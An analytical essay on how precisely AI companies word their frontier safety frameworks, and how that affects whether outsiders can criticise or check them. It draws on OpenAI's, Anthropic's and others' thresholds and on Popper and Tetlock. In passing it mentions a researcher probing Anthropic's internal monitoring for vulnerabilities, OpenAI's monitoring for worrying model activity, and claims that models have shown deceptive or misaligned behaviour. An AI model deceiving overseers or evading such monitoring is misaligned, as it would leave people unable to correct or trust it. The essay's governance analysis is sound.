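# How the specificity of AI risk commitments affects whether outsiders can criticise them

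## AI risk commitments and the outsiders who read them

AI risk commitments are public promises about how to stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, for example by helping a terrorist build a biological weapon. AI developers have made most of them voluntarily, in company policies and at international summits, and lawmakers have started to turn some into legal duties. Some commitments name a test and a pass mark, while others express little more than good intentions. This difference may affect accountability, because critics can challenge an exact promise more easily, and a developer who expects this may prefer to stay vague.

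On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, undertook to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", in the words of the preamble to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). Eight months earlier, Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had made a more specific promise in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Roughly, if a model reaches a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and survive without human help, Anthropic must protect it well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal it, and must pause training if it cannot do so.

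Readers with no access to these companies can make few effective criticisms of the first commitment. If a critic calls a signatory irresponsible, the signatory can reply that it understands responsibility differently, and the commitment is too vague to settle who is right. The second gives critics more to question. They can ask why the threshold is 50%, when a model that manages the tasks one time in five might already be dangerous, whether the tasks resemble what a model would have to do in the real world, and whether protection against criminals is enough if a foreign intelligence service wants the model too. They could also reject the whole method. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argued that the more precisely a threshold is defined, the less well it captures the danger it is meant to capture. Anthropic can answer these objections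 or concede them, and outsiders can see if it ignores them.

This comparison slightly misrepresents both documents. The 2024 text has firmer clauses further down, and Anthropic's promise is also vague in places, since nobody has specified how low a probability counts as "unlikely".

### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic's policy was the first frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Companies give these documents various titles, such as Responsible Scaling Policy or Preparedness Framework. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a framework as a set of protocols, "typically structured as if-then commitments", for the measures a developer will take when its systems reach predefined thresholds. In 2023, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale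 devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that then went by the name ARC Evals. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and in its announcement Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. A week later the nonprofit set out its own account, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A good policy, on this account, covers five matters:

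- limits: which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe;
- protections: which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk;
- evaluation: how the developer will catch early warning signs;
- response: whether it is prepared to pause if the safeguards are not ready;
- accountability: how others can check that it is keeping its word.

METR wanted developers to move from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". It counted on outside criticism when it designed these policies. It expected third parties to compare, criticise and stress-test them, and expected better policies to result. Under accountability, it listed opportunities for third-party critique and a guard against rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

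Anthropic built its version around AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Level 1 covers systems that plainly pose no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable for those capabilities to be useful in practice. Level 3 brought in the stricter security described above. Anthropic left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training any level 3 model. Its stated reason was that the higher levels concern systems nobody has built yet, which does make it hard for any developer to write precise promises.

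OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a framework marked "Beta", and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Four days later, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments that contain the "responsibly" phrase. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated and explaining how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, a requirement that bears directly on outsiders. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle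 East* (2024), that the commitments would "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".

Most of the other frameworks appeared around the deadline. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version up to July 2026 and dated seven first editions to February 2025, from Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. The collection covers twelve developers in all, including Magic, a smaller developer, and the South Korean company Naver. It has nothing from six of the sixteen original Seoul signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Seven of the twelve developers have issued at least two labelled versions, and Anthropic has issued nine.

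The parts recur across companies. The table follows METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Part of the framework | What the company sets out | Companies, of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Abilities that would make a model a severe risk | 9 |
| Security for model weights | Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
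| Deployment safeguards | Measures that stop users getting dangerous help | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it would hold a model back | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will bring out a model's best performance | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
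| Updates | How it will revise the policy | 12 |

"Weights" are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards, so nearly every framework covers their security. Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities during testing, matters because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough.

In OpenAI's second version, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model crosses the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release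 the model. An internal group reviews the reasoning behind the thresholds.

METR's counts show only whether a part is present, not how strong its language is. Even so, while all twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, only eight describe conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

### The if-then form

The clearest explanation of the logic behind these documents is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the original proposal. Under an if-then commitment, once a model has a named capability, the developer must have named safeguards ready, and it promises to hold back release or further development until they are. Karnofsky took the name from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio and colleagues, 2023), which urged companies to lay out "if-then" commitments and added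 that these should be "detailed and independently scrutinized".

The "if" part of Karnofsky's worked example, called a tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a "substantial" chance of success. According to the notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and "substantial" could mean more than 10%. Under the "then" part, the developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

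The ideal experiment for telling whether a model has reached the tripwire would give novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes. Researchers could set novices laboratory tasks with a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with as a dangerous one. They could have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service, to learn where in the process advice helps most. The simplest option is to put biology and chemistry questions to the model. Answering questions is easier than coaching a weapons project, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire. A good result is much weaker evidence, since the model may have memorised similar questions. Developers can allow for the uncertainty by acting when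 tests show that a model is getting close to the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

A company makes a judgement at each step from the feared outcome to the practical test, and outsiders can dispute each judgement if the company has written it down.

Much of the appeal of if-then commitments was political. People who think dangerous capabilities are imminent can expect such a commitment to produce strong safeguards soon, and people who doubt those capabilities will ever arrive can expect it to require little more than some testing, so both groups can agree to the same wording. Karnofsky, whose views on such commitments have since shifted, also listed weaknesses, including that the science of testing was very young and that careful companies might hold back while careless ones rushed ahead. For the second problem, the primer allows an "escape clause" that releases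 a developer if a rival outside the system is close to building something more capable. METR had suggested a similar clause in 2023, provided the developer publicly declared that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

Karnofsky also did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, so regulation would have to follow. Some now has. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must maintain one and send each update to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act also imposes reporting duties on frontier developers. Wording matters more under such rules, because when a company must comply with a document it writes itself, its obligations depend largely on how specific that document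 is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observed that legislators increasingly treat the frameworks as tools of accountability, while vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders here are all those without access to a company's internal evidence: academic researchers, journalists, campaign groups, rival firms, legislators and the general public. They rely mainly on the text of the framework. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, notes that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind attributed its own to "ongoing analysis" without giving the details. The reviewers could tell from the text that an explanation was missing, but not whether a good one existed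 inside the company.

Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a framework file but kept the same version label or web address. Most of the changes were trivial corrections, but in one, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it.

Besides the framework, outsiders can read system cards, which developers publish alongside a new model to report its test results and describe its safeguards. Readers can compare the reported scores with the company's thresholds, though the company chooses what to report. Outsiders can also test the model themselves, but only after its release and with its safeguards on. Anyone with an account can try to persuade it to answer requests it normally refuses, and researchers can run public benchmarks on it. Incidents and leaks reveal more, but they are unpredictable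 and often give only partial information.

An outsider normally cannot see the raw test data, how hard the testers tried, or the discussion in which executives decided that a result was acceptable. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to judge. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about such use. They propose disclosing information that readers now lack, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have decent reasons for some of this secrecy, since details of a safeguard can help an attacker get round it and details of a workflow can help a competitor. The Seoul signatories included an exception to disclosure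 for both risk and commercial sensitivity.

A few outside organisations have limited access to companies' internal systems. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of the filters that block misuse, and used the testers' findings to strengthen those filters. Such access depends on the company's consent, and most critics will never have it.

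The wording of a commitment is therefore a large part of the evidence most critics have. A reader of Anthropic's 2023 promise could dispute the 50% mark and the list of tasks without knowing anything about the company's internal results, but would need Anthropic's help to learn whether its staff had run the test properly. Does specific wording lead to better criticism, in which critics identify a clause, give a fact or reason bearing on it, and imply what would answer their objection? If it does, are developers and lawmakers better off keeping their promises vague?

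## What makes a commitment specific

A commitment is specific to the extent that its text settles what would count as keeping or breaking it. If a company's commitment is fully specific, two people who have the text and every relevant fact will have to agree on whether the company kept it, even if they disagree about whether the company behaved well. If the commitment is vague, they can reach different answers without misreading anything. Most real commitments fall in between, because they are exact about some matters and silent about others.

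### The parts of a commitment

A reader can look for nine parts in any if-then commitment:

- trigger: what has to happen before the duty applies;
- test: which evaluation decides whether it has happened;
- threshold: what result on that test is enough;
- action: what the company must then do;
- deadline: how soon it must act, and from when the time runs;
- person responsible: who decides, and who can overrule the decision;
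- verb: whether the company "will", "may" or "aims to" act;
- exceptions: when it can leave the action undone;
- publication: what it must tell outsiders, and when.

Companies often include some of these parts and omit others in the same sentence. In March 2025 METR compared passages from twelve frameworks. Anthropic's had a trigger for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To assess this, Anthropic would compare what such people could achieve with the model and with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. This specifies the attackers, the time they have and the baseline, but not how much help is "significant". Amazon promised that its development team would apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crossed a threshold, which identifies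 who must act but not what they must do. Microsoft deliberately left numbers out of its thresholds because it thought qualitative ones offered "important flexibility" while the science was young.

How specific a commitment is depends partly on its verb, which is easy to overlook. xAI's draft framework relied on quantitative benchmarks more than most, but xAI described its thresholds and procedures as ones that "could be used" to manage risk. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity by a model, so an alert that took 40 minutes would miss the aim without breaking a promise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by sorting the framework's practices according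 to whether OpenAI demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows them.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and was published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. Specificity falls mostly under the transparency criterion. Alaga and colleagues worried that two people could read an imprecise framework and disagree about what the developer had promised. To score well on clarity, a framework needs language that is understandable, precise, concise and consistent. To score well on comprehensiveness, it must include key elements, such as the pass and fail criteria for tests, and should be detailed enough for third parties to implement it independently. Alaga and colleagues compare this to replication in science, where a paper has to describe a method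 well enough for another laboratory to repeat it.

That last standard requires more detail than a critic usually needs. An outsider has to know what a rule forbids to catch a company breaking it, whereas another company's staff would need the test questions, the scoring method and the number of attempts the model gets to implement the whole framework. Clarity, as the rubric defines it, also differs a little from specificity, because the rubric penalises jargon and the most exact description of a test often contains a lot of it.

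### Four things specificity is not

Specificity is different from stringency, which is how much a commitment demands. Anthropic's 2023 promise applied when a model succeeded on 50% of certain tasks. A threshold of 95% would have been just as specific but far less stringent. A company that wanted to look rigorous without giving anything up could publish exact thresholds that it never expected a model to reach.

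A vague commitment can also be legally binding. Alaga and colleagues describe a "goals-based" approach to regulation, under which the law might require companies to keep risks to an acceptable level without specifying how. The text of such a law would settle very little about what counts as compliance until a regulator judged particular cases. Anthropic's promise, by contrast, was fairly exact, but no regulator enforced it. A commitment's verb affects its specificity because it determines whether inaction breaks the commitment, which is separate from whether anyone can punish the breach.

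A commitment can be specific without being transparent, because a company can have an exact rule and keep it private. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that it sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. One such test measures whether a model can find 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 bugs, and that this was below the indicative threshold for "High" capability, but it doesn't give the threshold. Staff who know the number may have a specific rule, but outsiders can't tell whether Astra fell short of it by one bug or by nine.

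Finally, a precise rule can be wrong. For the same system card, OpenAI set aside two older tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. Models were approaching the maximum score on one, and the other, OPQA, turned out to contain some problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. If OpenAI had promised to stop training when a model scored 100% on OPQA, the promise would have been exact, but no model could have triggered it.

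### Numbers with open terms

OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement contains more numbers than most. A model is "Critical" in this category if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI lists two signs, either of which would show this. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that the same step took about twenty weeks in 2024.

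It isn't clear how to count those weeks, which could run between two releases, two announcements or the ends of two training runs. In *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a critic on the forum LessWrong called the threshold "hardly falsifiable" and pointed out that OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement, say how to measure equivalence between releases or specify how long "several months" is. Better definitions might not be enough, because the underlying trends are so hard to measure. The critic cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, of how quickly the first stage of training becomes more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With uncertainty that wide, a fivefold acceleration over a few months could be hard to detect.

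The table checks the Critical threshold against the nine parts.

| Part | What OpenAI's wording settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Full automation of AI research, with two alternative signs | When a research agent is "superhuman" |
| Test | Nothing | How to tell that two improvements are equivalent |
| Threshold | One fifth of the 2024 time | How long "several months" is, and when the clock starts |
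| Action | Halt further development | Which work must stop, and which safeguards would end the halt |
| Deadline | Nothing | How soon the halt must begin |
| Person responsible | Leadership decides on an internal group's advice, and a board committee oversees | Little |
| Verb | "Halt", with no "may" | Whether this is an obligation, since it appears under the heading "safeguard guidelines" |
| Exceptions | A clause about rivals with weaker safeguards | Whether the clause could cancel a halt |
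| Publication | Test results and reasoning for "major deployments" | Whether this covers a model still in development |

The same critic also thought the threshold was too permissive, which is an objection to its stringency. If "several months" means six, and AI progress runs at five times its 2024 pace throughout, then two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace would happen before the threshold is met (the post rounds this up to three). But the critic had to guess that "several months" meant six. OpenAI could reply that it meant two, which would greatly weaken the objection without showing that anyone was wrong.

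OpenAI's lower threshold, High, has a similar weakness. A model reaches it when its impact, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra scored below its mark for High on the debugging test. Five days later, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported the company's statement that AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. Taken at face value, that sounds like three assistants for each researcher. OpenAI could answer that days of work are not the same as impact, or that agents do mostly routine jobs, and its definition would not rule out either answer.

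Some thresholds have no number. For its High level of biological and chemical risk, OpenAI specifies the 2021 baseline and describes the novice as someone with a basic relevant technical background, but it does not say how much help is "meaningful". A critic writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, could not tell whether the model would have to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, readings that differ by a factor of ten thousand. Karnofsky's suggestion that a "substantial" chance of success could mean more than 10% is rough, but it rules out most of that range.

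### Undefined responses and escape clauses

A commitment's trigger can be fairly exact while the required response is not. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The AI Lab Watch post, written when the framework appeared in April 2025, noted that these safeguards were "not yet specified". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it did not promise to do so.

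The gap began to matter on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. On 18 August its largest planned training run was on hold, smaller-scale training was going ahead, and OpenAI was still describing the revision of its framework as future work. It restarted a large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical.

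Whether OpenAI did "halt further development" depends on how the clause is read. If all work on the model must stop, the smaller training runs look like a breach. If the halt ends as soon as OpenAI writes down the safeguards it considers sufficient, the duty may have lasted only days. OpenAI could also argue that the duty began only when it formally gave Astra the rating, by which time the large run had already restarted. A reader with complete access to the company's records could still defend any of these interpretations, so more disclosure would not solve the problem, which lies in the wording.

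Escape clauses need the same close reading. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. An outsider can check for the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself judges the overall risk. A broad exception makes a commitment less stringent, but if its conditions are clear, readers can at least see by how much. Unclear conditions also make the commitment less specific, even if the main rule is exact.

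To prove a breach, an outsider must show that a model met the trigger, that the company failed to take the required action in time and that no exception applied. If one of these parts is undefined, the accusation can fail. Criticism of the rule itself doesn't need every part to be defined, because a reader can object to the one-fifth figure in OpenAI's threshold, or to the lack of a deadline, while the rest is unclear.

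### From an aspiration to a commitment

OpenAI's framework opens with the statement that the company is "committed to safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". An outsider can ask little about this beyond what "safely" means. Six additions turn the sentence into a specific commitment. The wording below is invented, but the test and the threshold come from the LessWrong critic, who proposed them to replace OpenAI's.

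1. Add a trigger: "If a model can carry out AI research projects by itself, we will take extra precautions." Outsiders can now ask why the company has singled out automated research when help with biological weapons might come sooner. They can also ask whether precautions that begin this late would do any good.

2. Add a test and a threshold: "A model meets this condition when its 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months." The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. The critic chose two months because a good human researcher takes about that long to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference will accept, and conceded that the figure was somewhat arbitrary. Why not one month? Why wait until the model succeeds half the time, when a company could run it many times and keep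 the best result? Researchers can also examine METR's tasks and argue about whether they resemble research.

3. Replace "extra precautions" with an action: "We will stop all training of that model and its successors, and use it only for safety tests." After the events of August 2026, an obvious question is whether small experiments count as training. Security specialists might ask what a stop achieves if thieves can still copy the model's weights.

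4. Add a deadline: "We will test each model every month during training, and stop within 24 hours of a result above the threshold." The critic put the doubling time of the horizon at about three and a half months. At that rate it grows by roughly a fifth between monthly tests, so an outsider can calculate how far a model might overshoot and ask the company to test more often or set the threshold lower.

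5. Say who decides, and use a firm verb: "METR decides whether a model has passed the threshold, and the chief executive must then order the stop." The critic wanted an independent body in this role, partly because OpenAI had listed outside evaluators of biological and cyber risks for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. Readers can ask who pays METR, how much access it gets and what happens if the chief executive refuses.

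6. Deal with exceptions and publication: "We allow no exceptions, and we will publish the score, the date of the result and the date of the stop within a week." Sceptics can ask whether the company would really stand still while a rival overtook it. Anyone can subtract one date from the other and find out whether it stopped in time.

The result is still incomplete by the standard of Alaga and colleagues. Staff at a second company who tried to implement it would have to ask which tools the model may use during the test, how much computing power it gets and how many attempts to average over. They would also have to ask what evidence would allow training to resume, which OpenAI also left out of its own Critical safeguards.

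## The argument that specific wording makes criticism possible

Outsiders could ask many questions about the invented commitment on a two-month time horizon, and answering different questions requires different details from its text. Most outside criticism of AI commitments falls into one of six categories.

| Kind | What the critic claims | What the text must contain | What else the critic needs |
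|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | The company did not do what it promised | A trigger and an action clear enough to check | Evidence of the company's conduct |
| Adequacy | Keeping the promise would leave too much risk | A definite threshold or safeguard | A view about the danger |
| Validity | The test does not measure the risk | A named test | Knowledge of how the test works |
| Retreat | The new version promises less than the old one | Clauses that a reader can compare across versions | A copy of the old version |
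| Comparison | The company promises or does less than a rival | A clause on the same subject as the rival's | The rival's document or record |
| Omission | The document leaves out something important | Nothing | A standard from outside the document |

Several of these appear in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. They examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They believe that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's understanding will most likely cause a disaster, so no framework was likely to satisfy them, but most of their objections don't depend on that belief. Anthropic had once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. They noted that the later version dropped this promise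 and that no other company had made it. They thought it far too permissive that OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company keep developing a model it rated a "high" risk even after safeguards. OpenAI had also promised to test a model whenever its effective computing power, which takes better algorithms into account, more than doubled. They asked, in effect, how OpenAI knew that a 1.5-fold increase could not produce a dangerous jump.

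In each of these cases, the company had written down something definite enough for a reader to dispute.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that specific commitments draw more criticism rests on roughly this reasoning:

1. To fault a commitment, a critic has to compare it with the company's conduct or with the risk.
2. Vague text fits almost any conduct.
3. Specific text rules some conduct out.
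4. Outsiders can observe the relevant facts.
5. Someone competent has a reason to look.

Therefore, specific commitments draw more substantive criticism than vague ones.

Premises 1 to 3 would show only that specific wording makes criticism possible. A specific commitment could still go uncriticised for years if nobody reads it or nobody can check it, so the argument also needs premises 4 and 5.

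Parts of this reasoning are common in writing about the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues argue that regulators, investors and the public can verify specific commitments and hold a company responsible for departing from them, while discretionary language limits what anyone can enforce. They also allow that a framework's purpose can be to help a company learn to manage risks that nobody understands well yet. Loose wording may suit that purpose, and they don't say which of the two purposes a framework should serve.

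### Theories, forecasts and promises

The idea that vagueness protects a statement from refutation is much older than AI policy. Karl Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled wondering in 1919 why Einstein's theory of gravitation seemed so different from the theories of Marx, Freud and Adler. Admirers of those three found confirmation everywhere. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue.

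Einstein's theory was riskier because it implied that the Sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the Sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could photograph those stars during an eclipse, photograph them again at night and measure the difference. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a good theory is "a prohibition" and that the more a theory forbids, the more testable it is. Astrologers avoid refutation by the "soothsayer's trick" of predicting things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail.

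The word "responsibly", like Adler's concept of inferiority, can be used to explain opposite actions. A company that releases a model early can say that responsible developers expose their safeguards to real users while the stakes are low, and one that holds the model back can say that responsible developers wait.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same trick among political experts. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. When a predicted event has not happened, the forecaster can also claim that it almost did, or that it still will. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) described pundits who seem to make bold predictions but never specify "the conditions, or a time frame, or likelihood". The conditions and time frame correspond to a commitment's trigger and deadline.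 This preference for vagueness is common, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), who used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study how much precision adds to foreign policy analysis.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner (2015), in the Wall Street Journal article *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, describe how American intelligence analysts reported in March 1951 that a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". One of the analysts, Sherman Kent, had meant about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Forecasting tournaments grade numerical estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The Soviets did not invade, so an analyst who said 20% would score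 0.04 and one who said 80% would score 0.64. Nobody could have graded the phrase both analysts had agreed to, because it didn't state a probability.

The analogy supports premises 2 and 3, but promises differ from predictions in relevant ways. Einstein's theory would have been wrong if astronomers had found no shift in the stars, whereas a limit may still have been a good one if a company trains a model past it, and the fault lies with the company. Popper's rule that a theory is better the more it forbids doesn't apply to promises either, since a promise never to train models on Tuesdays would forbid a good deal and be easy to check without making anyone safer.

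Companies also have more control over their promises than scientists and forecasters have over the events they predict, because a company can rewrite a promise before its trigger is met. Popper thought that reinterpreting a theory to save it from refutation lowers its scientific status. A company that rewrites a promise sometimes deserves more sympathy, because it may have discovered that its test was flawed. A company also chooses its own promises and usually decides whether it has kept them, whereas the American intelligence agencies that ran Tetlock's tournament chose more than 200 questions for its forecasters.

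Promises are in one respect easier to judge than probabilistic forecasts, because a single missed deadline is a breach. When a prediction market gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare and the court upheld the law, a journalist called the forecast wrong. Tetlock and Gardner reply that nobody can judge a single probabilistic forecast this way, since the market had also given the law a 25% chance of surviving. Critics would face the same difficulty if companies published estimates of the chance that their models cause a catastrophe, as Collman and colleagues want. Suppose one company puts the chance over the next few years at 2% and a rival puts it at 0.2%. If no catastrophe happens in that time, the first company will have given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 99.8%, so the result would barely help critics tell which estimate was better. They would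 have to attack the reasoning behind the figures.

### Omissions and vagueness as targets

Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that none of the five companies states how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or sets out a process for estimating the total. This is a counterexample to the first premise, because it compares the frameworks with standards from older industries, not with conduct or risk. They write that NASA often publishes both its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the thresholds that would prompt a halt. Oil companies distinguish risks they have formally documented from ones nobody at the company expected, and they use accident investigations to try to move risks from the second group to the first.

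They also criticise loose wording directly. Google DeepMind says that if its available safeguards might not be sufficient for a model, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". They object that "may" leaves the company free to continue with both. This objection is substantive and has an obvious answer, which is to write "will", so vague wording does not protect a company from criticism.

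*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* bases its method on OpenAI's wording, sorting the company's practices by how strongly it requires them. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI did not prioritise evaluating 21 of 24 AI risk categories from an MIT database, and that it "requests" some evaluations but "demands" none. Their argument that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file" is weak, because this is true of any voluntary policy, however firmly worded. Their objection to the chief executive's power is stronger, and it relies on an unusually clear sentence. OpenAI had written "for the avoidance of doubt" that its leaders could decide without the internal safety group, which had no power to "filibuster".

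Specific claims can also make omissions easier to criticise. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough, but it also promised a compelling case that it was not leaving any substantial threat unevaluated. Collman and colleagues compared the two statements and called super-persuasion "an obvious counter-example". If Anthropic had claimed only to consider a range of threats, they could have objected to the omission but could not have shown that it contradicted Anthropic's own claim.

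Some critics write the missing commitments themselves. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes what a careful person might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have now done this, or nearly, and that companies should therefore pause. A company can answer that it never made the promise. It can likewise tell Collman and colleagues that an industry as young as AI can't work like NASA. But a company criticised for missing its own deadline can't say that somebody else chose the standard.

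So the first premise should allow a third comparison, with a standard the critic supplies. This weakens the conclusion, because vague commitments do draw substantive criticism, although companies can more easily reject the standard it relies on.

### Clear cases and borderline ones

Vague words also rule out more than the second premise suggests. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considered a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases". "Responsibly" has a core too. If a company's own testers found that a model could coach novices through building a biological weapon, and the company released it with no safeguards, everyone would agree that the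 company had broken the promise it made in Seoul.

Real disputes are rarely so clear. Companies run some tests and add some safeguards, and critics argue about whether these are enough. Vagueness matters here partly because, in what Hart calls the penumbra, the words don't decide the case, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". A judge does this for laws. For voluntary AI commitments, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found no forum in which companies must justify their safety decisions, so each company interprets its own words. California's SB 53 has begun to change this, since a large developer can now be liable for violating the framework it published.

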